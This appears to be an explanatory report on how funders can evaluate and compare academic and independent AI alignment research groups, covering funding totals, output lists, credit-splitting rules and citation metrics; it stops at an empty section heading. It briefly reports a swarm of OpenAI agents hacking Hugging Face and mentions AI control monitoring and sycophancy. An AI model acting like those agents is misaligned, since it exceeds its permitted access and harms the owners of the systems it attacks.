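# Evaluating and comparing the research output of academic and independent AI alignment groups

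## What funders pay for and what they want to know

AI alignment is research on making AI systems act as their developers and users intend. It is part of AI safety, a wider field that also includes testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft, and developing ways to contain those that misbehave. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models (such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), do a large share of this work. University groups and independent organizations do much of the rest, often on grants from philanthropists, with some money from governments and the labs.

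Funders of alignment research eventually ask what their money achieved. Answering that question after the grantee has spent the money is called retrospective grant evaluation. The answer depends partly on who gave the money and what the grant paid for.

### Who pays

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, an update from early September 2026, reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and a pace that would pass $1 billion in 2026. Commitments in August 2026 alone were $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

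Calculating results per dollar requires knowing what these totals include. They cover technical safety research, security and fieldbuilding (training programs, events and other efforts to bring people into the field), so only part of the money buys research. They are also commitments rather than spending. The same update lists more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a nonprofit research lab, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress. Other tallies for 2025, near $400 million, cover a different set of grants. They add up the public grants of two Coefficient funds, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks more widely. Coefficient gave over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, according to its chief executive, Alexander Berger, in his *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). In the post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*,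 Coefficient staff expect roughly $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures alone in 2026, with more from other donors.

The remaining funders are smaller, and their totals are no easier to compare. Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* reports that Longview, which advises large donors, directed over $50 million in 2025 to more than 50 projects on several kinds of catastrophic risk. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, was finalizing more than $130 million in grants in 2026, according to *Resilience in the age of AI* by Wojciech Zaremba, the foundation's head of AI resilience. Model safety is one of four areas in that program, along with biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) uses donors' contributions to make mostly small grants, many to individual researchers.

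Governments also fund alignment research. The Alignment Project, a grant program of the UK's AI Security Institute, had £27 million available in February 2026 and made its first awards to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the £27 million because, it said, progress would benefit from independent researchers pursuing approaches that complement its own.

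Much of the philanthropic money also originates in AI companies. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that the fortunes of Moskovitz and of Jaan Tallinn, another major donor, depend heavily on AI. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, describes independent scrutiny of the labs as dependent on the labs' own valuations. More money may follow from Anthropic's stock market listing. According to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, the company's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, worth $112 billion at the offering price. However, the pledge is not specific to AI safety, and many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares before spring 2027. The origin of the money is a possible conflict of interest, since a donor may hold a stake in the companies that its grantees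 examine.

### Academic and independent groups

An academic group is a research group inside a university, whose members usually also teach, study for degrees or draw on university funds. An independent group is either a research organization outside both universities and AI developers, usually a nonprofit, or a researcher working alone on grants. Academic and independent groups compete for some of the same money. The AI Safety Fund, which has over $10 million from four AI companies and several philanthropies, chose 11 recipients from more than 100 proposals in one cohort. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the University of Toronto, the California Institute of Technology, and the independent groups Apollo Research and FAR.AI among the recipients.

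The computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI), a well-known academic group, at the University of California, Berkeley in 2016. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, also works on alignment. Independent groups include Redwood, Apollo, and METR, a nonprofit that tests what frontier models can do. These two kinds of employer differ in four ways that affect evaluation.

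Academic and independent groups differ in what they pay researchers. Universities employ professors and support doctoral students, and several funders often contribute to one person's salary. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in a publication funded mainly by Coefficient, puts the average computer science doctoral stipend at roughly a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. Nonprofits have to compete more directly with the labs for experienced people, and Coefficient encourages its grantees to budget for higher salaries and more computing power. A dollar therefore buys more hours of a doctoral student's work than of a nonprofit researcher's, though not necessarily the same kind of work.

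Academic and independent researchers also have different career incentives. A doctoral student needs a thesis, and a junior professor needs publications to earn promotion. Both have reason to turn a result into a peer-reviewed paper even when everyone who could use it has already read the preprint. Staff at an independent group don't have to satisfy a promotion committee, but their group depends on a small number of donors renewing their funding, so they have more reason to produce work those donors can recognize as useful.

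Academic and independent researchers both post preprints, but independent groups rely more on their own websites and on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where discussion is quick and most readers are already in the field. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, told the publication Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he considers very long for frontier research. Krueger had earlier collected researchers' reasons for avoiding the usual venues from people outside universities, and one was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. That is efficient, but academic specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, sometimes rediscover existing methods because they don't engage with the mainstream literature. An evaluator who consults only researchers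 in the same group may mistake such work for new.

Independent groups are generally closer to frontier labs than academics are. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from these labs. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reported that Redwood was one of two main outside organizations OpenAI brought in after a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Academics more often study models from outside the labs. Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they must join a company to work on the best models, although some company employees report having little more access than academics do. Being close to a lab makes it easier for a group to get its work used, but harder to tell whether the lab chose the work on its merits or because it knew the people.

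Some cases fit neither description neatly. MATS is a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors from universities, nonprofits and frontier labs. A doctoral student might spend a few months there under a mentor from a lab, then publish the result with a university affiliation. The Mathematical AI Safety Institute raises a similar problem. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*, Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, is founding it with an initial $10 million from Coefficient and aims to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January 2027. The institute looks independent in form, but it will recruit from a profession whose members train and mostly work in universities. If some recruits keep their university posts, evaluators will have to decide which institution to credit for their papers.

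### From money to lower risk

Grants differ in what they pay for as well as in who receives them. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2025), which offered about $40 million for technical safety research, invited separate applications for research expenses, single projects of six months to two years, start-up packages for new academic labs, general support for existing nonprofits, and the founding of new organizations. A funder can judge a project grant by the results of that project. General support pays for everything a nonprofit does, including its failures, while a start-up package may produce results only after several years of hiring and teaching. Judging all three by the papers that appeared within 18 months would be unfair to the academic lab.

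Whatever the type of grant, the funder is relying on a chain of cause and effect:

- Money pays for staff time, along with computing power and other expenses.
- Staff time yields outputs, meaning anything a group produces that others can use, such as a paper, forum post, dataset, benchmark, software tool, model test or policy report.
- Some outputs lead to uptake, which is documented use by someone able to act on them, such as a frontier lab or a government.
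- Uptake, if the work is sound and the user applies it well, lowers the risk of serious harm.

Redwood's research on AI control illustrates the chain from output to uptake to lower risk. Control methods constrain and monitor an AI system on the assumption that it may be working against its operators. A paper describing such a method is an output, and a frontier lab running its agents under that method is uptake. But risk falls only if the method prevents damage an agent would otherwise have done. The chain can also break earlier, if the project fails or nobody reads the paper. Uptake can even increase risk if a weak safeguard gives a lab the confidence to deploy a model it should have held back.

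Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, describe three ways Coefficient hopes to lower risk: better visibility into what AI systems can do, safeguards against the worst outcomes, and more capacity in the field. Capacity grants involve more steps between the funding and its results. For example, a training grant may lead to a paper that a former fellow writes four years later at an organization the funder never supported.

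Nobody can observe whether a grant reduced the risk of an AI catastrophe, because there is no world without the grant to compare with ours. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe over some period is 10%, and that a very good grant lowers it to 9.9%. If no catastrophe happens, the funder has seen an outcome that was 90.1% likely if the grant worked and 90% likely if it did not. The ratio of the two is about 1.001, so the outcome should raise the funder's odds that the grant worked by only about a tenth of one percent. A catastrophe would also be weak evidence, since it was possible in both cases.

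It can be unclear even whether an intervention would help or harm. Berger and Oehlsen recall that in 2020 a colleague could not say whether tighter regulation of AI would reduce catastrophic risk or increase it. They also cite two papers from groups that Coefficient had funded. One suggested that language models could help untrained people develop pathogens, and the other found that current models did not substantially raise the risk of a biological attack. The studies looked at somewhat different conditions, but a funder that scored them by how far they confirmed its fears would have marked down the second for its conclusion, even though either could have improved decisions.

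So every measure in use stands in for the last link by recording something earlier in the chain. There are four main kinds of evidence:

- **Citations** show how often later papers refer to a group's work. They record attention from other researchers, and they come more readily to groups that write for academic venues.
- **Use by frontier labs** shows that a company has adopted a method, test or finding. It is closer to the point where risk arises, but labs do not disclose everything they use.
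- **Influence on policy** shows that research fed into a law, a standard or a government decision. Many people usually contribute to such a decision, which makes one group's part hard to isolate.
- **Expert judgment** comes from asking people who know the subject how good or useful the work is. Experts can give credit for a valuable negative result that nobody cites, but in a small field they often know the people they are judging.

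Funding is a weaker measure than any of these because it measures only inputs. Coefficient Giving calls its own funding totals a "proxy" for the number of promising opportunities it is finding, and says that moving money is not its goal.

### Three decisions an evaluation can serve

How much evidence a funder needs, and of which kind, depends on what it is about to decide.

The most common decision funders make is whether to renew a grant. According to Stan, Redwood was running on a $36 million grant before Coefficient's staff recommended a further $70 million or more. To decide on a renewal, a funder needs evidence that the group did good work and a view of what more money would add, but doesn't need to rank Redwood against CHAI. Evidence of good past work doesn't establish what more money would add. For example, Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity with its new grant, and its record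 as a small team only partly indicates what a team three times the size will do.

Choosing between groups is harder, because the funder needs a measure that works for both. Raw counts of papers or citations aren't comparable when one group publishes at conferences and the other on a forum, and university overhead and shared funding complicate cost comparisons. New organizations have no track record. When Coefficient approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, for Resolution, a new alignment organization led by Geoffrey Irving, it could examine only the track records of the people involved.

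A funder may also evaluate old grants to improve its own judgment. Such a review examines the funder's reasoning, and the grantee's quality is only part of the evidence. An excellent group can be a poor use of a grant if another donor would have paid for the same work. A grant's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. To learn from old grants, a funder needs a written record of what it expected when it approved each one, and it has to review the disappointments as well as the successes. Some people in the field would like a public charity evaluator to do part of this work for all donors. The need for these reviews is growing as decisions get faster, because funders have fewer chances to catch a mistake beforehand. Coefficient has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides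 the lead investigator. It approved the money for Tsimerman's institute 12 days after the first conversation. That speed may well be right if little time remains.

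## Listing what each group produced and deciding who gets credit

An evaluator needs a list of what a grant produced to judge what it achieved. A few early choices about what to include in the list and whom to credit can reverse a comparison between two groups before anyone has read a paper.

### Making the list

The evaluator first chooses the period to cover and the unit to evaluate, which can be a grant, a project, a person or a whole group. The unit should match the decision. A funder renewing a project grant needs that project's outputs, while a funder choosing between two organizations needs everything each produced, whoever paid for it. The choice of unit also determines which work is listed when researchers change groups. For example, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn published several pieces on interpretability on LessWrong while still a fellow, according to MATS's *Advance your career in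 AI alignment & security*. Those pieces belong on a list of Hobbhahn's work but not on a list of Apollo's.

The period over which papers are counted should run past the end of the grant, because papers from the grant's last year come out later. It should also be the same for both groups, because the field is growing so fast that a group counted over a later period would look better. According to *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a study of three large machine learning conferences, safety papers made up 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 and 8.3% in 2026.

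No single source holds everything, so the evaluator combines the group's website, its researchers' Google Scholar pages, preprint servers, conference proceedings, forums and code repositories, and then asks the group what is missing. *Mapping technical safety research at AI companies* collected papers through keywords in preprint titles and links on the companies' own websites. When a reader sent in papers that had been missed, the researchers replied that most fitted neither method. They declined to add the papers because ad hoc additions would have made the data inconsistent.

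Combining sources creates duplicates. The same work may appear as a forum post, a preprint and a conference paper, but a group should be credited for it only once. Matching titles catches many duplicates but not all, because authors sometimes rename papers between submission and publication. Mistakes in merging records can be large. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), which compared six universities with five companies, merged records by title and generally kept the peer-reviewed version. Its data still lacked one of OpenAI's best-known papers, on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations, and instead included an earlier version with none.

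The evaluator then decides which outputs concern safety. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) had to write its own definition because no authoritative one existed, according to its *How we define AI safety*. The difficult cases are truthfulness, reliability and explainability, which researchers in both AI safety and AI ethics consider part of their field. *Whose Safety?* (2026), an analysis of 69,290 papers, puts this work in a separate category and reserves "safety" for misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. That rule would exclude most of the output of a university group that works mostly on reliability. Far more of it would count under the rule in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, where the initial filter accepted any paper with a word such as "bias", "robustness" or "evaluation" in its title or abstract. Both rules are defensible, but the evaluator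 should choose one before seeing the results and, if possible, apply it without knowing which group wrote each paper.

The last step is to record where the authors worked and who paid them. Preprint records often lack structured affiliations, so Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, took affiliations from a scholarly database and the web versions of papers, then used a language model to label each paper academic, industry, mixed or unknown. The three models they tested on 100 records each labeled 86% to 91% of them correctly. At that accuracy, a group with 20 papers could have two or three mislabeled.

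The labels are a bigger problem for a funder because none of the four is for independent nonprofits. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) groups nonprofits with universities as "non-industry". Neither dataset can show whether academic or independent groups produced more, so the funder has to redo the coding.

Acknowledgments are the usual source of information about funding. In the conference data behind *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) is credited in 120 safety papers and the LTFF in 10. These figures are minimums, because the search covered only the opening part of each acknowledgments section and some authors don't name their funders. Acknowledgments also don't show how much of the work a grant paid for.

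### How the choice of papers decides the result

Researchers who map the field have collected papers in three main ways: from conferences, by keyword or automatic classifier, and by hand. Each method favors a different kind of group.

Conference papers are the easiest to collect and have all passed peer review. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers that three conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026, based on their titles and abstracts, and counted 2,328 as safety papers. Of these, 657 were about interpretability and nine were about AI control, on which Redwood has worked extensively. Five were about model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study the result. A funder who relied on this list would think that almost nobody works on control. The study's own caveat is that a large part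 of safety work appears as preprints, workshop papers, reports and blog posts.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) starts with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences and keeps the 6,442 on safety or ethics. It excludes preprints because they haven't been peer-reviewed and because many later reappear as conference papers. Those reasons are sensible for a study of how two research communities collaborate, but excluding preprints from a comparison of grantees would favor university groups.

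Keyword searches of large databases cover more work. ETO searches hundreds of millions of articles, according to its *Still a drop in the bucket*. But a keyword search can miss work that uses different vocabulary, and academics sometimes write "steerability" where forum authors write "alignment". The database may also omit a group entirely. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* found so few OpenAI and Anthropic publications in its main database that it added more from the companies' websites. It tracked only universities and companies, so Redwood or METR could not have appeared as an institution, whatever the keywords.

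Selection by hand can include work that is missing from databases. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, an annual survey, includes forum posts. *Methodology* describes how its compilers gathered about 3,300 candidate links for the 2025 edition and kept between 700 and 800. They tried automatic filtering, found that it left systematic gaps, and went through the filtered links by hand. Independent groups do better on such a list, but the result depends on what the selectors read and whom they know. The compilers caution that an omission is not strong evidence against a paper or a researcher.

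Some collections mix these methods. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* started with about 350 papers, gathered some 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and used an AI model to pick out the safety papers. The database grew to nearly 4,000 papers and, as the author acknowledges, is biased toward the starting ones. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) started with the peer-reviewed collection from *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) and added papers and preprints from 35 labs and from individual researchers, reaching 1,780. Its list of organizations includes Redwood, METR and CHAI but not Apollo or MATS, whose papers could be included only by another route. A comparison of Redwood with Apollo using these data would mostly reflect the fact that only Redwood was on the list.

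### A study of 200 papers

Doctoral students in the social sciences mapped co-authorship in 200 hand-picked AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025, meant to represent what practitioners regard as the canon. They started with landmark papers and found more through X, LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and Google Scholar searches for prominent researchers. They then checked the collection against four reading lists: LessWrong's selection of its best AI safety posts, CHAI's recommended materials, Boaz Barak's AI safety syllabus at Harvard, and the references in a textbook by Dan Hendrycks. The 200 papers had 1,815 authors at 363 institutions.

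The students drew one network of people and one of institutions. In the network of people, a paper with *n* authors links each pair of them with a weight of 1/√(*n*−1), which keeps papers with very long author lists from dominating the network. In the network of institutions, a paper with *a* authors at one institution and *b* at another adds a link between the two with a weight of ln(1 + *ab*). A paper with ten authors adds a weight of about 3.3 if they are split five and five, and about 2.3 if they are split nine and one.

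More than 95% of the authors belonged to a single connected network. People with several affiliations provided many of its links. They were under 10% of all authors but over 60% of the top quarter by betweenness centrality, which measures how often a person lies on the shortest path between two others. Most people with several affiliations had changed sector in mid-career.

Elite universities ranked highest among institutions on eigenvector centrality, a score that rises when an institution's partners are well connected. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had the most papers in the collection but ranked much lower on centrality, and the students concluded that the labs are relatively insular. Otherwise, institutions of different types often collaborated. Assortativity, the tendency to work with one's own type, was 0.087, where zero means no such tendency.

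Centrality measures connections, though, so a funder shouldn't treat it as a measure of output or quality. A nonprofit whose staff write excellent papers with one another would score lower than a university whose students spend their summers at several labs, even if the university's papers were ordinary.

Readers also questioned the collection. One pointed out that MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers. The reader estimated that adding papers from other fellowships and nonprofits would bring the total to between 400 and 500, many of them missing from the original 200. The reader also thought universities might have looked so central partly because fellowship programs draw their mentors from other institutions.

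The students accepted much of the criticism. They agreed that a larger, less selective collection would be an important check, and they plan to make one. They had avoided keywords at first because they feared it would distort the picture of a fragmented field. They also acknowledged that the universities' position might be an artifact, since fellows may list a graduate program as their affiliation even when they did the work elsewhere. They plan to count how many authors with several affiliations have ties to a fellowship.

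Adding more papers won't solve this unless the labels also improve. If papers by MATS fellows are listed under the fellows' universities, adding 185 of them could make universities look even more central.

The rule for crediting papers can greatly change a ranking. For one count in *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, researchers credited each paper to the organization they presumed had led it. They credited a fellowship as the host even if it appeared only in the acknowledgments, but credited a company only if its own staff led the work. MATS came first with 48 papers, ahead of Mila, an academic institute in Montreal, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. When they instead credited every organization with an affiliated author, DeepMind had 107 papers, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. The researchers add that their classifier credited Mila with leading papers more readily than it did the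 companies.

### Splitting the credit for one paper

Whole counting gives every institution with an author on a paper credit for one full paper. Fractional counting splits a single credit among them. *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method* (Waltman and van Eck, 2015) describes several ways to split it. Suppose a paper has six authors, with three at a university, two at a nonprofit (including the first author) and one at a frontier lab.

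| Method | University | Nonprofit | Frontier lab | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole counting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Fractional, equal share per author | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 1 |
| Fractional, equal share per institution | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| First author only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Waltman and van Eck generally prefer to divide credit by author, or by the addresses on the paper, rather than by institution. If nine of ten authors work at one institution and the tenth at another, the first institution probably did more than half the work, but dividing by institution would give it only half the credit. They object to whole counting because it counts a joint paper several times, which inflates the results of fields with a lot of collaboration. CWTS Leiden Ranking's *Indicators* (2025), the guide to a ranking of universities, recommends fractional counting for measures of scientific impact.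 Users of the ranking can switch between the methods, and *Counting methods introduced into the bibliometric research literature 1970-2018* (2020) notes that switching changes the order of the universities.

The choice between whole and fractional counting matters because academic and independent groups may collaborate to different degrees. Suppose a university group has 12 papers, each with two of its own members among six authors, and a nonprofit has six papers written entirely by its staff. Whole counting gives the university group 12 papers and the nonprofit six, while fractional counting reduces the university group's total to four and leaves the nonprofit's unchanged. Fractional counts are fairer for comparing output per dollar, because each group's budget paid for only part of a joint paper. Whole counts are useful to a funder who wants to know how many projects a group contributed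 to.

Sharing credit equally among authors is still crude. On a six-author paper, the doctoral student who ran the experiments gets the same one-sixth credit as a colleague who commented on a draft. MATS features a paper on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, under the name of one fellow, Meg Tong. Because the paper has 19 authors, MATS gets credit for one paper by whole counting and about 0.05 of a paper by fractional counting. Neither figure measures how much of the work Tong did.

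Long author lists distort maps of collaboration even more than they distort totals. *Constructing bibliometric networks* (2016) describes a network of universities in which 0.05% of publications accounted for 62% of all co-authorship links under whole counting and 4.0% under fractional counting. The weights in the 200-paper study reduce this effect but don't remove it. Under the students' formula, the links from a ten-author paper add up to 15 and those from a fifty-author paper add up to 175, so five times as many authors produce nearly 12 times the total link weight.

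### Authors with two affiliations

Suppose one of the three university authors is a doctoral student who did the work on a fellowship at the nonprofit and lists both affiliations. The student's share of the paper is one sixth, or about 0.17. Waltman and van Eck would divide it equally, so the university and the nonprofit would each get 0.42. Giving the whole share to the nonprofit, where the work took place, would leave the university with 0.33 and the nonprofit with 0.50, the reverse of the result if the student counted only toward the university.

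*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* assigned each author to a single institution. If an author was affiliated with one of the 11 institutions being tracked, the paper used that affiliation, and otherwise it used the first one listed. This rule prevents double counting and works well enough for comparing the tracked institutions. It would be a poor rule for comparing academic with independent groups unless the list covered both. For example, someone who worked at both Berkeley and Redwood would count for Berkeley, because Berkeley was on the list and Redwood was not.

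A funder can assign credit more accurately by asking the author where they did most of the work and who paid for that time. If nobody answers, splitting the credit equally between the groups is a reasonable default. The evaluator should also record the author's employer, the host program and the mentor's employer separately, so that someone else can recalculate the totals under a different credit rule. If reassigning the shared authors' papers from one group to the other changes which group ranks higher, the evaluator can't tell from the list of papers which produced more.

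The same problem comes up with funders. A student on a university stipend may also have a small grant from the LTFF and computing power from a fellowship. Each funder could report the resulting paper as its own, so adding up their reports would count it three times.

### Work that databases miss

Standard databases cover formal publications best, and some rankings based on them count only part of what they cover. The CWTS Leiden Ranking counts only articles and reviews in selected journals and leaves out conference proceedings, where much machine learning research appears. A funder using it would miss much of what university groups publish and nearly everything on forums.

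Forum posts usually lack the identifiers and reference lists that databases rely on. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* acknowledges that its database underrepresents blog posts and anything else without a formal preprint. Readers noticed that the database had nothing from Distill, an online machine learning journal, and lacked two papers from the site where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected preprints but say they may have missed discussion on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. These gaps most affect independent groups, especially people working alone, who may have no institutional website to search. Reviewers later found little public output from some LTFF grants, which may be partly because the work was hard to find and partly because projects failed.

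Software is easy to overlook because a list of papers leaves it out. Joseph Bloom, a former MATS fellow now at the UK AI Security Institute, maintained TransformerLens and wrote SAE Lens, two packages for interpretability research. If other researchers use a package in 50 papers, they get credit in a count of papers, but its maintainer may get none. Both academic and independent groups write such tools, so how much credit a group loses depends more on the work it does than on whether it is academic or independent.

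Academic groups probably leave more of their negative results unreported than independent groups do, although nobody can count what researchers never wrote up. A failed experiment is hard to publish at a conference and does little for a thesis, so a doctoral student has little reason to write it up. An independent researcher can describe the failure in a forum post in an afternoon. The post may save others months of work, but a list limited to conference papers will omit it.

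Some work stays private on purpose. A nonprofit that tests a model for a frontier lab may have to keep the findings confidential, and advice to a company or a government often leaves no public record. The Shallow Review lists separately the organizations that are active but have no public technical output for the year. Counting publications most underrates independent groups close to the labs, since it can show little or no output even in their busiest year.

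The practical remedy is to ask every group to list its output on the same form, with separate lines for papers, posts, software, negative results and confidential work. Groups tend to count their own output generously. MATS, for instance, counts more than 220 publications that it "helped produce", a phrase that could cover large or small contributions. The evaluator therefore needs a link to every public item and someone outside the group who can confirm that any confidential work exists.

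The evaluator can also use these lists to test any database the funder plans to use. Suppose the evaluator has confirmed 40 outputs each from a university group and a nonprofit, and the database contains 34 of the university group's and 12 of the nonprofit's. A count from the database alone would suggest that the university group had produced almost three times as much, when the two had produced the same number.

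## Counting citations and reading them correctly

Once an evaluator has a list of outputs, they can look up how often other researchers have cited each one. This is quick and costs almost nothing, so funders and universities use citation counts widely. But a count also depends on the paper's age, its topic and how well known its authors are, and an evaluator who ignores these can easily rank two groups in the wrong order.

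### Three ways to measure citations

A paper's raw citation count is the number of later works that cite it. A group's total is the sum of the counts for its papers. With fractional counting, a paper with 100 citations adds 50 to a group's total if the group supplied half the paper's authors.

The h-index combines the number of papers with their citations. The physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed it in 2005 for individual researchers, though organizations now use it too. A group's h-index is the largest number *h* for which *h* of its papers have at least *h* citations each. A group whose five papers have 50, 18, 6, 4 and 3 citations has an h-index of 4, and it would still be 4 if the first paper had 5,000.

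When recruiting for its summer 2026 program, MATS reported more than 150 papers, more than 7,400 citations and an h-index of 37. An h-index of 37 means that 37 papers have at least 37 citations each, which guarantees only 1,369 citations and doesn't show how the other 6,000 or so are spread across papers. An h-index also can't exceed the number of papers, which limits how high a new organization can score. Hicks and Wouters (2015), in *The Leiden Manifesto for research metrics*, a set of ten principles for evaluating research, add that a researcher's h-index rises with age even without new papers. It also varies between databases, and some computer scientists have an h-index of about 10 in the Web of Science but 20 to 30 in Google Scholar. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025) points out that the h-index doesn't adjust for the number of authors, so a paper with 19 authors counts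 as much for each of them as a paper written alone.

The normalized citation score corrects for age and field. It is a paper's citations divided by the average for papers of the same field and year:

normalized score = *c* / *m*

Here *c* is the paper's citation count and *m* is the average count for its field and year. A score of 1.0 is average. With invented numbers, an older paper can have four times as many citations as a newer one and half the score:

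| | Older paper | Newer paper |
|---|---|---|
| Year of publication | 2022 | 2025 |
| Citations | 120 | 30 |
| Average for its field and year | 80 | 10 |
| Normalized score | 1.5 | 3.0 |

A few highly cited papers can raise the average so far that almost every other paper scores below 1.0. *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2022) reduces this problem by replacing each citation count *c* with ln(1 + *c*), then dividing by the average of those logarithms for the field and year. Suppose that average is 3.2 for the older paper's field and year and 1.5 for the newer one's. The older paper still scores 1.5, because ln(121) is about 4.8. The newer paper drops from 3.0 to 2.3, so it still ranks higher but by a smaller margin.

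Hicks and Wouters prefer percentiles to averages. The evaluator compares the share of each group's papers that are in the top 1%, 10% or 20% for their field and year. Suppose a nonprofit has nine papers that score 0.5 and one that scores 12, while a university group has ten papers that all score 1.2. The nonprofit's average is 1.65 and the university group's is 1.2, even though nine of the nonprofit's ten papers scored lower than all of the university group's. Percentiles would stop one paper from deciding the comparison, but a funder doesn't always want that. A funder who practices hits-based giving, which means backing many risky projects in the expectation that a few large successes will supply most of the value, would want to read the paper that scored 12.

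The choice of field can matter as much as the choice of formula. According to ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, a 2024 analysis of articles from 2017 to 2022, the average AI safety article had 33 citations and the average AI article had 16. A paper with 24 citations would therefore score 1.5 as an AI paper and 0.7 as a safety paper. A proper calculation would compare papers from the same year, but a paper could still be above average in one field and below average in the other. ETO also counted work on algorithmic fairness and explainable machine learning as safety research, so its safety average is a poor benchmark for a paper on AI control. A narrower field would fit better but might contain too few papers. Only nine papers in the conference data described earlier were about control, so one highly cited paper could greatly raise the average.

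### Age

ETO's averages also show how the age of papers affects citation counts. A later update, covering 2018 to 2023, lowered the safety average to 28 and left the AI average at 16. The safety average could have fallen without safety papers becoming less useful, because the new period dropped articles from 2017, which had had the most time to collect citations, and added those from 2023, when safety research grew unusually fast. A field with many recent papers will have a low average whatever their quality, since those papers have had little time to be cited.

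The effect is larger when the groups differ only in when they started. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* uses a tracker of what fellows published after joining the program:

| Cohort | Fellows | Fellows with a publication | Mean citations per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 26 | 14 | 41.7 |
| 5.1 | 25 | 19 | 45.9 |
| 6.0 | 42 | 26 | 33.0 |
| 6.1 | 33 | 31 | 37.8 |
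| 7.0 | 27 | 19 | 10.3 |
| 7.1 | 46 | 37 | 18.9 |
| 8.0 | 21 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 8.1 | 75 | 47 | 8.3 |
| 9.0 | 87 | 12 | 2.2 |

Mean citations per fellow fall from 33.0 in cohort 6.0 to 2.2 in cohort 9.0. This doesn't show that quality fell, because the fellows in cohort 6.0 had had about two years to publish and those in 9.0 about six months. Dividing by elapsed time doesn't correct for this, because citations don't arrive at a steady rate and most of the newest fellows had not yet published anything. It still gives about 1.4 citations a month per fellow for cohort 6.0 and 0.4 for 9.0.

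Age doesn't explain everything in the table, because citations don't fall steadily from older cohorts to newer ones. Cohort 8.1 averaged 8.3 citations, while the older cohort 8.0 averaged only 0.9. MATS lists anyone who took part in several cohorts under the latest one, so the cohorts ending in .1 may contain more people who stayed on and had longer to work. The difference may also be partly due to chance, since cohort 8.0 had only 21 fellows.

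MATS also tested whether a model could use information from the application form to predict which fellows would publish at all. It measured accuracy by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen fellow who published higher than a randomly chosen fellow who didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. The AUC was between 0.72 and 0.78 for the four cohorts tested, which MATS calls moderate.

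Those values are probably too high. MATS calculated them in-sample, testing each model on the same fellows used to build it, and expects lower values on new people. The samples were also small. For cohort 8.0, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.56, barely better than guessing, to 0.97. The outcome was narrow too, since a fellow with one ignored preprint counted the same as a fellow with three influential papers.

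For cohorts 8.0 and 9.0, the strongest predictor was a reviewer's score for the applicant's earlier publications. People who have already published tend to publish again, so a program that recruits them will have a longer list of papers than one that recruits beginners, even if it teaches its participants less.

The website with this analysis lists no author or publisher, but the work appears to be MATS's own. MATS (2026) is the front page for 31 related analyses, generated on May 10, 2026. The analyses use applications, mentors' evaluations and alumni records, which an outsider probably wouldn't have, and they recommend changes to the program's next selection round. A funder should therefore treat the figures as a grantee's internal data. They still give a more candid picture than promotional material, because they include cohorts that look bad.

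### Companies, universities and the missing nonprofits

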